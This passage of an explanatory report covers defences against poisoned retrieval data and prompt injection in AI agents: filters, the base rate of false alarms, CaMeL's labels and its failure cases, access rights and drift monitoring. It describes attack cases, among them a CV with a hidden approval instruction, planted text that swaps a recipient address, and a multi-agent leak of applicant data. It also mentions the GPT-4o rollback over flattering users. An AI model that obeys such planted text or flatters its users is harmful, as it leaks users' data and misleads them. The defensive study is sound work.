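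*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) relies on most combinations of retrieved passages being clean. Ten passages make 45 pairs. If two passages are planted, 28 pairs are entirely clean, which is a majority. If three are planted, only 21 pairs are clean, which is less than half. The system turns each combination into a vector and finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors, on the theory that the clean ones lie close together. With a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, it answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. The researchers say they don't assume strict separation between clean and planted passages, but they later use a separability assumption to tie the result to the clean ones. They designed the defence for false texts, not injected instructions.

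An attacker can imitate agreement between texts. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAGSentinel* that several planted documents can support one another while resembling the clean ones. Their defence instead measures how each passage changes the internal numbers of a separate model when that model reads it alongside the question. The system subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of what is left. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, and outliers have limited effect on it. The system then removes passages far from that point and passes at most half of those retrieved to the language model.

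When one passage in ten was planted, the attacker's answer appeared at most 11% of the time, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. However, discarding half the passages reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions that need facts from several documents from 76% to 61%, even when there was no attack. The defence also requires most passages to be genuine. With four or more planted passages, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. Quan and colleagues recommend the defence as one layer alongside monitoring and control over who can write to the store, not as a substitute for vetting.

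*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system unrelated to the filter of the same name by Cheng and colleagues. The system first trains the retriever to rank planted passages lower. The language model then answers once using all five retrieved passages, and five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. A passage looks suspicious if removing it changes the answer a lot or makes the model more certain. This takes six runs of the model instead of one.

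No attack succeeded against the missing-passage check in tests on general-knowledge questions. But the planted texts were correct passages that a language model had rewritten, and the researchers acknowledge that real attacks may be stronger. The check is also weaker when only one passage contains the answer, because removing that passage changes the answer too. Two planted passages that make the same claim could both go undetected, since removing either one leaves the other in place.

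### Why most alarms are false

A very accurate filter can still be wrong nearly every time it flags a document, if planted documents are rare. Suppose a filter catches 95% of planted documents and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and 1 document in 1,000 is planted. In a store of 100,000 documents, it would catch 95 of the 100 planted ones and wrongly flag 1,998 clean ones, so only about 1 in 22 flagged documents would be planted.

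| | Planted | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Passed | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are correct. The filter rarely flags a clean item, but there are 999 clean items for every planted one.

Published tests rarely show this problem, because researchers plant far more than 1 item in 1,000. Cheng and colleagues added five planted texts for each question and fetched 15 texts. If all five were among them, a third of the batch was planted, and 96% of alarms from the filter in the table would be correct. The 2% false-alarm rate in the table is also slightly optimistic. With no attack under way, Cheng and colleagues' filter wrongly flagged 2.3% to 6.3% of clean texts, depending on the dataset. They measured 20.5% to 47.2% for TrustRAG, a competing defence. With a 6.3% false-alarm rate and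 1 planted item in 1,000, only about 1.5% of alarms would be correct, even if the filter still caught 95% of planted items.

Automatic deletion would therefore destroy about 21 clean documents for every planted one. Cheng and colleagues argue that the clean text their filter removes is generally irrelevant or poor, and losing two pages may do little harm to a deployer with 100 on the same subject. The loss matters much more if one of the deleted pages is a supplier's only safety notice. False alarms also tend to affect some kinds of text more than others. Quan and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for speakers of less-resourced languages, because its measurements may be less reliable for these speakers' questions.

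Quarantine makes those mistakes reversible. The system should record which filter flagged each document and why. A reviewer would have to read about 22 flagged documents to find one that was planted, which would cost about €230 at the €10.45 per check that the Icelandic researchers paid. If nobody has the time or budget to review the queue, wrongly flagged documents stay excluded as if they had been deleted, and they still cost money to store.

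A second filter can shorten the queue. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 130 of the 2,093 documents would remain, and 69% of them would be planted. Five more planted documents would be missed. Independence is again hard to achieve, because two filters that both penalise odd writing will flag many of the same clean documents.

Deleting documents without review requires much stronger evidence. For nine in ten flags to be correct at the same catch rate, a filter could wrongly flag only about 1 in 9,500 clean documents. An exact match with a known planted document might meet that standard, but a high perplexity score wouldn't. Even a correct flag may concern one sentence in a long passage, and Cui and Liu point out that removing the whole passage discards useful material. Their system records the text the model received and, after a bad answer,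 masks parts of that text and reruns the question to find the words responsible.

Live search leaves no time for a person to review pages before the system answers. The system can leave a flagged page out of the current answer and log the decision, but one flag is not enough reason to block the whole site. If a reading in a temperature feed looks wrong, the system can use the median of nearby stations while someone checks it.

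## The case for limiting what outside data can do

Use controls limit what ingested data may cause a system to do, store or reveal. Some hostile text will get past any filter, and the deployer won't know which documents contain it. Supporters of use controls argue that because language models can't reliably separate data from instructions, deployers should limit the damage such text can do.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

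A website might look up a booking by pasting the surname from a web form into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If somebody types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, a badly written site passes it on as part of the command, and the database may reveal or alter everything it holds. Programmers fix this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form entry separately, so that the database treats the entry as data whatever it contains.

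In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words and parts of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both make an attack harder, but neither separates instructions from data as firmly as a database does.

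David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that anyone can fully repair a language model. The worst case is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. A deployer should limit those tools with ordinary software whose rules don't depend on the model. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be the wrong choice.

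Newer models resist these attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 tests with planted instructions on each of five models. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But these attacks came from a benchmark, and real attackers adapt. The researchers cite a large public competition in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model. Even with zero successes in 949 tests, the true rate could be as high as 0.4%, which would give an attacker a 98% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, similarly argues that detectors that catch 99% of attacks are not good enough for application security.

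### Fewer privileges, checked at each use

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to give each agent only the privileges its task requires. Every tool, data source and memory store gives attackers another way into an agent.

Checking those privileges only when the agent starts isn't enough. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a customer-support agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on those approvals. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses it to reach sensitive account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The system could have refused the attacker's requests if it had checked each one as it came in.

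David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An airline's assistant reading a passenger's email could then log a complaint, as the passenger could, but not approve a refund. The lower privileges must last as long as the email stays in the prompt, because the model may act on a sentence it read ten steps earlier.

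Read-only access is one of the easiest limits to enforce. If the assistant's database account can't write, the assistant can't change a booking, whatever it reads. It could still reveal one, so read-only access alone does little to protect confidentiality. Even fetching a web page can leak private data, because the requested address can contain it.

### Limits on outbound traffic

An AI agent can be used to steal data when it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that get the agent to read private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. A public search assistant may have no private data to steal, and an assistant that reads medical records is much safer if network controls restrict it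 to a few approved addresses.

As with an allowlist of sources, the software that makes the connection should enforce the limit. But an approved address isn't always safe. If it belongs to a large email or file-sharing service, the attacker may have an account there too, so the rule needs to cover the recipient as well as the site.

### Separating reading from acting

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. The quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. It stores its answer under a name such as "email summary 1", and the privileged model can have the software display that summary without reading it. The agencies' guidance recommends a similar split, with separate Reader and Actuator roles.

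This stops a planted instruction from calling a tool directly, but it can still change what the tool receives. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the quarantined model copies private notes into an email reply and the assistant sends the reply as planned.

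Labels that follow the data can prevent this. Each label records where a value came from and who may see it, and a value made from several others takes on all their labels. If a summary draws on a stranger's email, labelled "untrusted", and a bank balance, labelled "secret", the summary is both untrusted and secret. Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against a rule, such as a ban on sending secret data outside the company. The software doesn't interpret the text, so an attacker can't get past the check by rewording it.

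### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which combines labels with the two-model design. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where "capabilities" are the labels. Willison explains the system with the example of a user who asks it to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

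The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python before any part of the system has read the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and tracks the labels. When a step involves understanding outside text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the policies, which are rules about what data may go where.

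| Step in the program | Origin of the data | Policy check |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the last email | Outside | Always allowed |
| Find Bob's address in the email | Outside, because the email is | None, as the quarantined model has no tools |
| Send the reminder | Wording from the user's request, address from outside | Allowed if the address is already trusted; otherwise ask the user |

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. Outside data can't add an action to the program, a guarantee that Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. It can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, a program might book one flight if seats are available and another if they aren't, and a false seat count could make it book the wrong one. The policies add a guarantee about the data each tool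 receives, but only if somebody has written them correctly.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter labelling everything correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found cases that CaMeL's tracking misses. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the removal, so CaMeL leaves the mark labelled as public, even though anyone who sees it learns that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs that its tracking has no such gaps. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Debenedetti and colleagues called for more work on one.

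### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). A loss of seven percentage points would be small for most deployers, but later tests found larger losses.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. They ran only 16 tasks, three times each, so the margins of error are about 25 points either way. But a large drop is plausible because some banking tasks require the agent to act on a file's contents, which a strict policy forbids.

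CaMeL can lower task success even with its policies turned off. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it this way on industrial maintenance tasks in which several agents work together. The success rate fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because CaMeL writes its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, while CaMeL can only follow the steps it planned. If better models write better plans, as these figures suggest, the loss should continue to shrink as models improve.

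Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan covering every screen that might appear, including cookie notices and failed clicks. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

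Connecting several agents also creates a new weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second sent messages, and a third coordinated them. Each used CaMeL. The user asked for a summary to be sent to a colleague. The coordinator pasted the summary, which included text planted in the database, into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent trusted the whole instruction, so it treated the planted text as part of the user's command and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

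The researchers' repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The repair lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points. It may be difficult to apply when a deployer connects agents from different vendors, since every agent has to preserve the labels.

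General-purpose assistants lose the most from these restrictions. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An airline whose agent only rebooks cancelled flights loses very little, because it can write the few plans it needs in advance.

### Human approval

When rules can't determine whether an action is safe, the system can require a person to approve it. The agencies recommend approval where mistakes could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need it. Otherwise, a planted instruction could cause the agent to skip approval.

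For high-stakes actions, the agencies also want several agents to agree before a person approves. This adds little protection if the agents use the same model and read the same document, because text that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

The approval screen should show the actual recipient and amount, and where each came from. A summary written by the model is less reliable because the planted text may have influenced it. Willison also highlights the CaMeL paper's warning that people who face constant requests begin to approve everything. At 20 seconds each, 150 requests a day would take 50 minutes. If the system automatically allowed payments under €500 to known suppliers, perhaps five requests would remain, and somebody could read those properly. The system would also need a daily limit on the total it allowed automatically, because an attacker could split a large payment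 into small ones.

### What the system may write to memory

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that an agent's earlier conversations may contain material derived from untrusted data, and say later tasks shouldn't inherit it. *SPA* (2026) describes agents that keep working across many requests. In its design, the model that reads outside text has no tools and no access to the memory of the plan, and it must reply in a set format.

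A deployer can apply the same idea to stored notes. Only a request from the user should create an entry, not text from a web page or email by itself. Text that arrives through a link, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, should also count as outside data, even if it appears where the user normally types.

Fixed fields also limit what the assistant's notes can hold. A travel assistant might have fields for a home airport, a seat preference and dietary needs, which would leave nowhere to store a request to remember a company as a trusted source. Free-text notes are more useful, but they can hold instructions as easily as facts. If the deployer allows them, each note should keep its source, date and label, so that a claim from a website remains untrusted when the assistant reads it again. Telling the user about each new note and deleting old ones after a set time would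 limit the harm from any bad notes that are still saved.

### Access rights in a shared document store

Some limits protect documents from the system's own users. Suppose an airline keeps its contracts with partner airlines in one RAG store, and staff at those partners use the same assistant. An employee of one partner asks what ground-handling fee is normal. The closest text is in a rival's contract, so the retriever passes that contract to the model, and the answer includes the rival's fee. This happens because the retriever runs under an account that can read everything, including files the employee could not open.

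This is another confused deputy problem, although here nobody attacked the system. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but only needs those of the person asking.

The system has to check the user's permissions each time it retrieves documents. If it checks only when it adds a document to the store, the permissions can become outdated as people change jobs and files change owners. Telling the model to keep certain passages confidential is not enough, because the passages are already in the prompt and a cleverly worded question may extract them. Each chunk therefore needs a link to its original document, so that the retriever can look up who may currently read that document.

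The retriever should also apply these rights before it ranks the results. Suppose it instead picks the ten closest chunks from the whole store and then removes those the person may not read. If the person may read 5% of the store, and relevance is unrelated to permission, there is about a 60% chance that no chunks remain (0.95¹⁰). The assistant would then say it had found nothing, even if the store held a useful document the person was allowed to read.

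Stored answers need the same protection. If the system saves an answer for reuse, only people allowed to read all the documents used to write it should receive it. Error messages can also leak information. For example, "you may not open *Planned redundancies, March*" reveals that redundancies are planned.

Even a person with the right permissions may not need the model to see every detail. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) replaces sensitive values with reference numbers before the data reaches the model. The model can plan with the references and short summaries, while separate software holds the real values and authorises each action. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, 0.64% of attacks succeeded.

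### False facts

None of these controls would have stopped the chatbots from finding and repeating Germain's hot-dog ranking, because they needed no unauthorised action to do it. Live search is supposed to pass outside text to the user, so a policy against that would make the feature useless.

Tests of agents show the same limitation. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) blocked all but one attack in four sets of AgentDojo tasks. In that case, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the planted recommendation to the user along with the other reviews. The researchers argue that the benchmark was wrong to count this as a successful attack, since their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That is reasonable for a test of unauthorised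 actions, but a real customer would still have read the recommendation and might have followed it next time.

False data can also make an agent misuse an action that the user did authorise. Garby and colleagues attacked their own system in 1,296 runs, and only two of the attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. A stricter setting blocked the attack but also stopped the agent from making payments based on any outside file. Foerster and colleagues tricked their agent into clicking an advertisement that contained a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan already included closing cookie notices, so the click broke no rule.

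The objection is therefore correct about what people believe, but only partly correct about what agents do, because a limit can still reduce the loss when false data leads to an automatic action. Suppose the weather insurer owes €500 to each of 2,000 customers if the temperature passes 30°C. One false reading could cost it €1 million. If the system can pay out no more than €50,000 until a second station confirms the reading, the loss is limited to that amount, even if the false reading passed every other check.

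If people believe a false answer from an AI system, the deployer can't cap the resulting harm or take the belief back. Labelling a claim as coming from a single website helps a little, but readers may ignore the label. Where a false answer could do serious harm, it is safer to restrict which data the system may use. For example, an assistant could quote any web page about restaurants but answer questions about medicine doses only from vetted documents.

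## The case for monitoring feeds and keeping changes reversible

A deployer may vet a data source once and then rely on it for years. A weather agency could replace a sensor soon after the review, or a supplier could hire someone who fills in forms differently. Supporters of monitoring argue that an initial review cannot detect later changes, so safety depends on noticing them and being able to return to an earlier state.

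The main strength of this approach is that nobody has to predict the cause of a problem. For example, OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would have worked equally well if the cause had been poisoned training data. However, monitoring finds a problem only after some bad data has got in. The harm depends on how long the problem goes unnoticed and how much of it the deployer can undo.

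### Kinds of drift

Here, *x* is a model's input and *y* is the right answer, which researchers call the label. P(*x*) describes how often each input occurs, P(*y*) describes how often each answer is right, and P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that an answer is right given the input. Any of these can change. The last column of the table follows *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026).

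| What changes | Example | Visible before the right answers arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| P(*x*) | A stormy winter brings a ferry company more high winds, but each wind speed stops as many sailings as before | Yes |
| P(*y*) | Fraud rises from 1% to 5% of a bank's payments, but fraudulent payments look the same as before | Partly |
| P(*y*\|*x*) | The ferry company buys ships that can sail in winds that used to stop them | No |

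These changes overlap, because P(*y*) is the sum of P(*y*|*x*)P(*x*) over all inputs. Suppose high winds blow on 20% of days and stop half the sailings on those days, while calmer winds stop 2%. The company then cancels 11.6% of sailings. If high winds blow on 40% of days, it cancels 21.2%, although the effect of wind on ships is the same. If high winds still blow on 20% of days but new ships cut cancellations on those days to 10%, the total falls to 3.6%.

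The right repair depends on what changed. According to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review that cites Roschewitz and colleagues on this point, mistaking a change in P(*x*), the distribution of inputs, for a change in how common a disease is can lead to a correction that makes a model's probabilities less accurate.

A feed that changes its units without notice is a harder case. Suppose the ferry company's model predicts cancellations from wind speed in kilometres per hour, and the weather agency switches to knots. A gale of 74 km/h now arrives as 40, which passes any sensible range check. The model treats it as 40 km/h and predicts that the ferries will sail. Both P(*x*) and P(*y*|*x*) appear to have changed, although the weather and the ships have not. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of fault as data corruption,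 because the relation the model should learn has not changed. The company should convert the units. Retraining on knots would also seem to work, but the model's predictions would be wrong again if the agency noticed its mistake and switched back.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a set of inputs has shifted. The deployer divides the possible values into bins and compares each bin's share of the baseline data, *e*, with its share of the live data, *a*:

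PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a bin's share rises and negative when it falls, so no term is negative and a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. The ferry company might choose four bins that each held a quarter of last year's wind readings.

| Wind | Baseline *e* | Live *a* | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
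| Lightest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Light | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Strong | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Strongest | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.228 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher one may mean the model needs rebuilding. The ferry company should therefore investigate, probably starting with the loss of strong winds, which accounts for 60% of the index.

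The basis for those marks is weak. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to Lewis, who named the index and used the marks in a credit-scoring example in 1994. He did not tie them to sample size. According to *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018), people apply the marks without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. Solozobov reports that financial firms typically use 0.2 as the sign of a significant shift, so one firm would call the ferry company's 0.228 serious and another would only investigate it.

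When Potgieter and colleagues drew samples of 50 from an unchanged population, using ten equal bins, the index reached the rebuild threshold of 0.25 in 23.6% of runs. That threshold is clearly unsuitable for samples this small, because it would trigger needless rebuilds almost a quarter of the time. With samples of 500 and a real shift, the index reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of runs. This is less of a problem, because the true index was 0.1 and a rebuild may not have been necessary.

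A better threshold accounts for the sample size. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of readings roughly follows a chi-square distribution, a standard statistical curve whose shape here depends on the number of bins. With four bins, the product stays below 7.8 about 95% of the time. An index of 0.228 from 30 readings gives 6.8, which could easily be due to chance. The same index from 100 readings gives 22.8, which is almost certainly a real change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that the critical value of the index falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of bins. This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. Wind readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical, so 100 of them contain far less information than 100 taken on different days.

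With a very large sample, even a trivial shift can be statistically significant. Potgieter and colleagues therefore ask the deployer to choose the largest shift it can tolerate in any bin, such as five percentage points, and then calculate the threshold from that limit and the sample size.

The index can miss a large change when a bin is empty. Suppose the strongest winds, which usually make up a quarter of the readings, disappear from the feed, and each of the other three bins now holds a third. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the formula that Potgieter and colleagues give leaves out empty bins. The index is then only 0.072, which the usual thresholds treat as no change. Replacing the zero with 0.001 gives about 1.45. A deployer should check which rule its software uses and set a separate alarm for empty bins.

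### Counting mistakes

Counting the model's mistakes is a more direct test. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the drift detection method. It was the first algorithm to set separate levels for a warning and for drift, according to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020). After *i* predictions, *p* is the share that were wrong, and *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*) estimates how much *p* varies by chance. The software stores the values of *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest as *p*min and *s*min. It gives a warning when *p* + *s* reaches *p*min + 2*s*min and declares drift at *p*min + 3*s*min.

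Suppose the ferry model got 90 of its first 900 predictions wrong. Then *p* is 0.10 and *s* is 0.01, so the warning level is 0.12 and the drift level is 0.13. The agency now switches to knots, and the model starts getting 40% of its predictions wrong.

| Predictions | Errors | *p* | *s* | *p* + *s* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90 | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 0.110 | Lowest so far |
| 920 | 98 | 0.107 | 0.0102 | 0.117 | Normal |
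| 940 | 106 | 0.113 | 0.0103 | 0.123 | Warning |
| 970 | 118 | 0.122 | 0.0105 | 0.132 | Drift |

At 20 sailings a day, the test would reach the drift level in three or four days. The method then trains a new model on the examples that arrived after the warning, which would number only about 30 here. A long and stable record also makes the test slower. If the model had made 90,000 predictions before the switch, with the same 10% error rate, the test would need about 600 more predictions to reach the drift level, roughly ten times as many as in the first case. A deployer can avoid this slowdown by restarting the count from time to time.

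Gama and colleagues tested the method on 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market. A model trained on all the earlier data got 18.7% of the last day's price movements wrong, compared with 12.5% for one trained on the last year and 10.4% for one that used the drift test. But the last two figures differ by only one prediction, because a day has 48 half-hours. The results for the last week are more convincing, with error rates of 23.5%, 24.7% and 19.9% respectively. The best training period the researchers could find with hindsight gave 19.0%.

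The error rate can also rise when the model is no worse on any kind of case. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that this happens when a model makes more mistakes on one kind of case and that kind becomes more common. Suppose a bank's model misjudges 30% of fraudulent payments and 2% of honest ones. If fraud rises from 1% to 5% of payments, the total error rate rises from 2.3% to 3.4%. Retraining may still help, but the bank should check the error rate for each group before deciding whether to retrain.

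### When the right answers come late

The ferry company learns the right answer on the day of each sailing, but a bank may wait weeks because it often learns of fraud only when a customer complains. If the bank screens 1,000 payments a day and the answers take 30 days, it will make 30,000 decisions after the fraud changes before the first relevant answer arrives. Until then, the measured error rate will look normal. The drift detection method can't detect the change sooner, because it assumes feedback after each decision.

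Retraining can also fail when answers arrive late. *When Does Oversampling Help* (2026) divides the delay by the time the change takes to complete. If a new type of fraud replaces the old one over 40 days and answers take 10 days to arrive, the ratio is 0.25, which the paper treats as safe. If answers take 80 days, the ratio is 2. The old type has then disappeared before its answers arrive, so a model trained on them learns to detect fraud that no longer occurs.

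Input monitoring can cover part of the gap because it doesn't need the correct answers. Solozobov tested it on about 590,000 online transactions, adding artificial drift and withholding the correct answers for 30 to 180 days. A combined set of indicators detected every change that affected P(*x*) but none that affected P(*y*|*x*) alone. No better indicator of the inputs could have detected those changes, because the distribution of inputs was the same before and after. This is particularly worrying for fraud detection, because criminals have reason to make their payments look ordinary.

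Another substitute is the model's average confidence, which is a fair estimate of its accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. But after a change in P(*y*|*x*), the model may be wrong much more often and still be just as confident. Solozobov warns that the estimate will then tend to be too high.

It may be better for the bank to investigate some payments early. If it investigated 20 randomly chosen payments a day, it would detect a rise in errors as large as the ferry company's after three or four days instead of a month. The sample has to be random because investigating only the payments that the model flagged would miss the fraud it had begun to let through.

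### Drift in real systems

Google Flu Trends is the classic example of drift in a public system. From 2008, Google used search queries to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness before the official figures came out. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. One likely cause was that Google's own engineers had changed its search service, for instance by suggesting related searches, so the same amount of illness produced more flu queries (a change in P(*y*|*x*)). The official figures arrived only about two weeks late, so anyone who compared the two could see the error. A simple projection from those figures was more accurate than Google's estimates. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

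In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested three methods of detecting changes in data, using chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 emerged and images with artificial changes. They found that a model's performance alone was a poor guide to whether its data had changed, so an alarm about the inputs is also weak evidence that the model has lost accuracy. Detection depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics, so a method that works in a large hospital may miss the same change in a small clinic.

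*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* looked for harmful data shifts among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its monitoring did not need to know the correct answers, and it detected shifts caused by demographics, hospital types, admission sources and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor detected drift significantly improved performance during the pandemic. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* puts the gain over an unchanged model at 0.44 AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and a perfect model scores 1, so the gain would cover nearly the whole range between them, and the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

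Most of this research is retrospective and uses stored data. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in 2026, found few recent reports on clinical monitoring in actual use. There is good evidence that drift happens and that software can detect some of it, but much less evidence on whether hospital staff act on the alarms in time.

### Stale documents and daily test questions

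A document store can go out of date without any change in its contents. If a partner airline cuts its baggage allowance from 32 to 23 kilograms and the assistant's copy still lists 32, a PSI won't detect the discrepancy because the inputs haven't shifted.

Each document carries the date when somebody last confirmed it and an expiry date, after which the retriever should drop it or warn the user. The right period depends on how often the subject changes. If baggage rules each change once a year on average, at random times, about 8% will have changed 30 days after a check (1 − e^(−30/365)) and 22% after 90 days. A deployer that can tolerate 10% of its rules being out of date should confirm them monthly. The history of an airport may need no expiry date. As with a feed, downloading the same page again shouldn't by itself renew the expiry date.

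A deployer can also run a fixed set of test questions every day and compare the responses with an answer key. This is the closest substitute for counting mistakes, and it doesn't require waiting for the right answers. The airline might use 100 questions about baggage, refunds and pets. Some should have answers that almost never change, since a wrong response points to a fault in the model, the retriever or the index. Others should depend on facts that change often, to catch stale documents. A few should have no answer in the store, to check that the assistant replies that it has no answer.

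The daily score can hide a problem because it stays the same if five answers improve and five get worse, so staff should also look at which answers changed. They also have to keep the answer key current, or the assistant will lose marks for reading a new rule correctly. The questions cover only a small part of the document store. If 100 questions draw on 300 documents out of 20,000, a randomly placed bad document has a 1.5% chance of being among them. Daily questions are therefore good at finding broad failures, such as a broken index, but very likely to miss one planted page on an obscure subject.

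### Fallback values and automatic cut-offs

When a live feed fails its checks, systems commonly fall back on the last-known-good value, the most recent reading that passed. This fallback should have a time limit based on how fast the true value can change. Suppose a weather insurer pays out above 30°C, the last good reading was 28.9°C, and the temperature can rise by 2°C an hour. It could reach 30°C in 33 minutes. After that, the system should stop using the old reading to decide whether the insurer owes its customers money, because the temperature may have passed the threshold.

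An automatic cut-off disconnects a feed without waiting for a person, and it will do so far too often if it acts on a single failed check. A check that runs every minute with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about 14 false alarms a day. Requiring three failures in a row reduces false disconnections to about one every two years, but lets in two more minutes of bad data. This estimate assumes that false alarms are independent. The real rate will be higher because a passing storm, for example, could easily cause three in a row, but the rule is still a big improvement.

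There also needs to be a rule for when to restore a suspended feed. If one good reading were enough, a faulty sensor could switch the feed on and off all day. Sadeghian and colleagues use a longer test for retraining. After corruption, their system blocks retraining until 200 records in a row have passed or a time limit expires. They also update the baseline only with data that passed the checks, because bad data would otherwise gradually shift the standard used to judge the feed.

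NIST (2026), the US standards agency, is drafting security controls for predictive AI, including systems that read sensor data and order repairs automatically. Its outline lists fail-safe procedures and automated responses to integrity violations as possible additions. NIST has not yet written the details, so deployers have to choose their own limits.

### Versioned indexes and staged release

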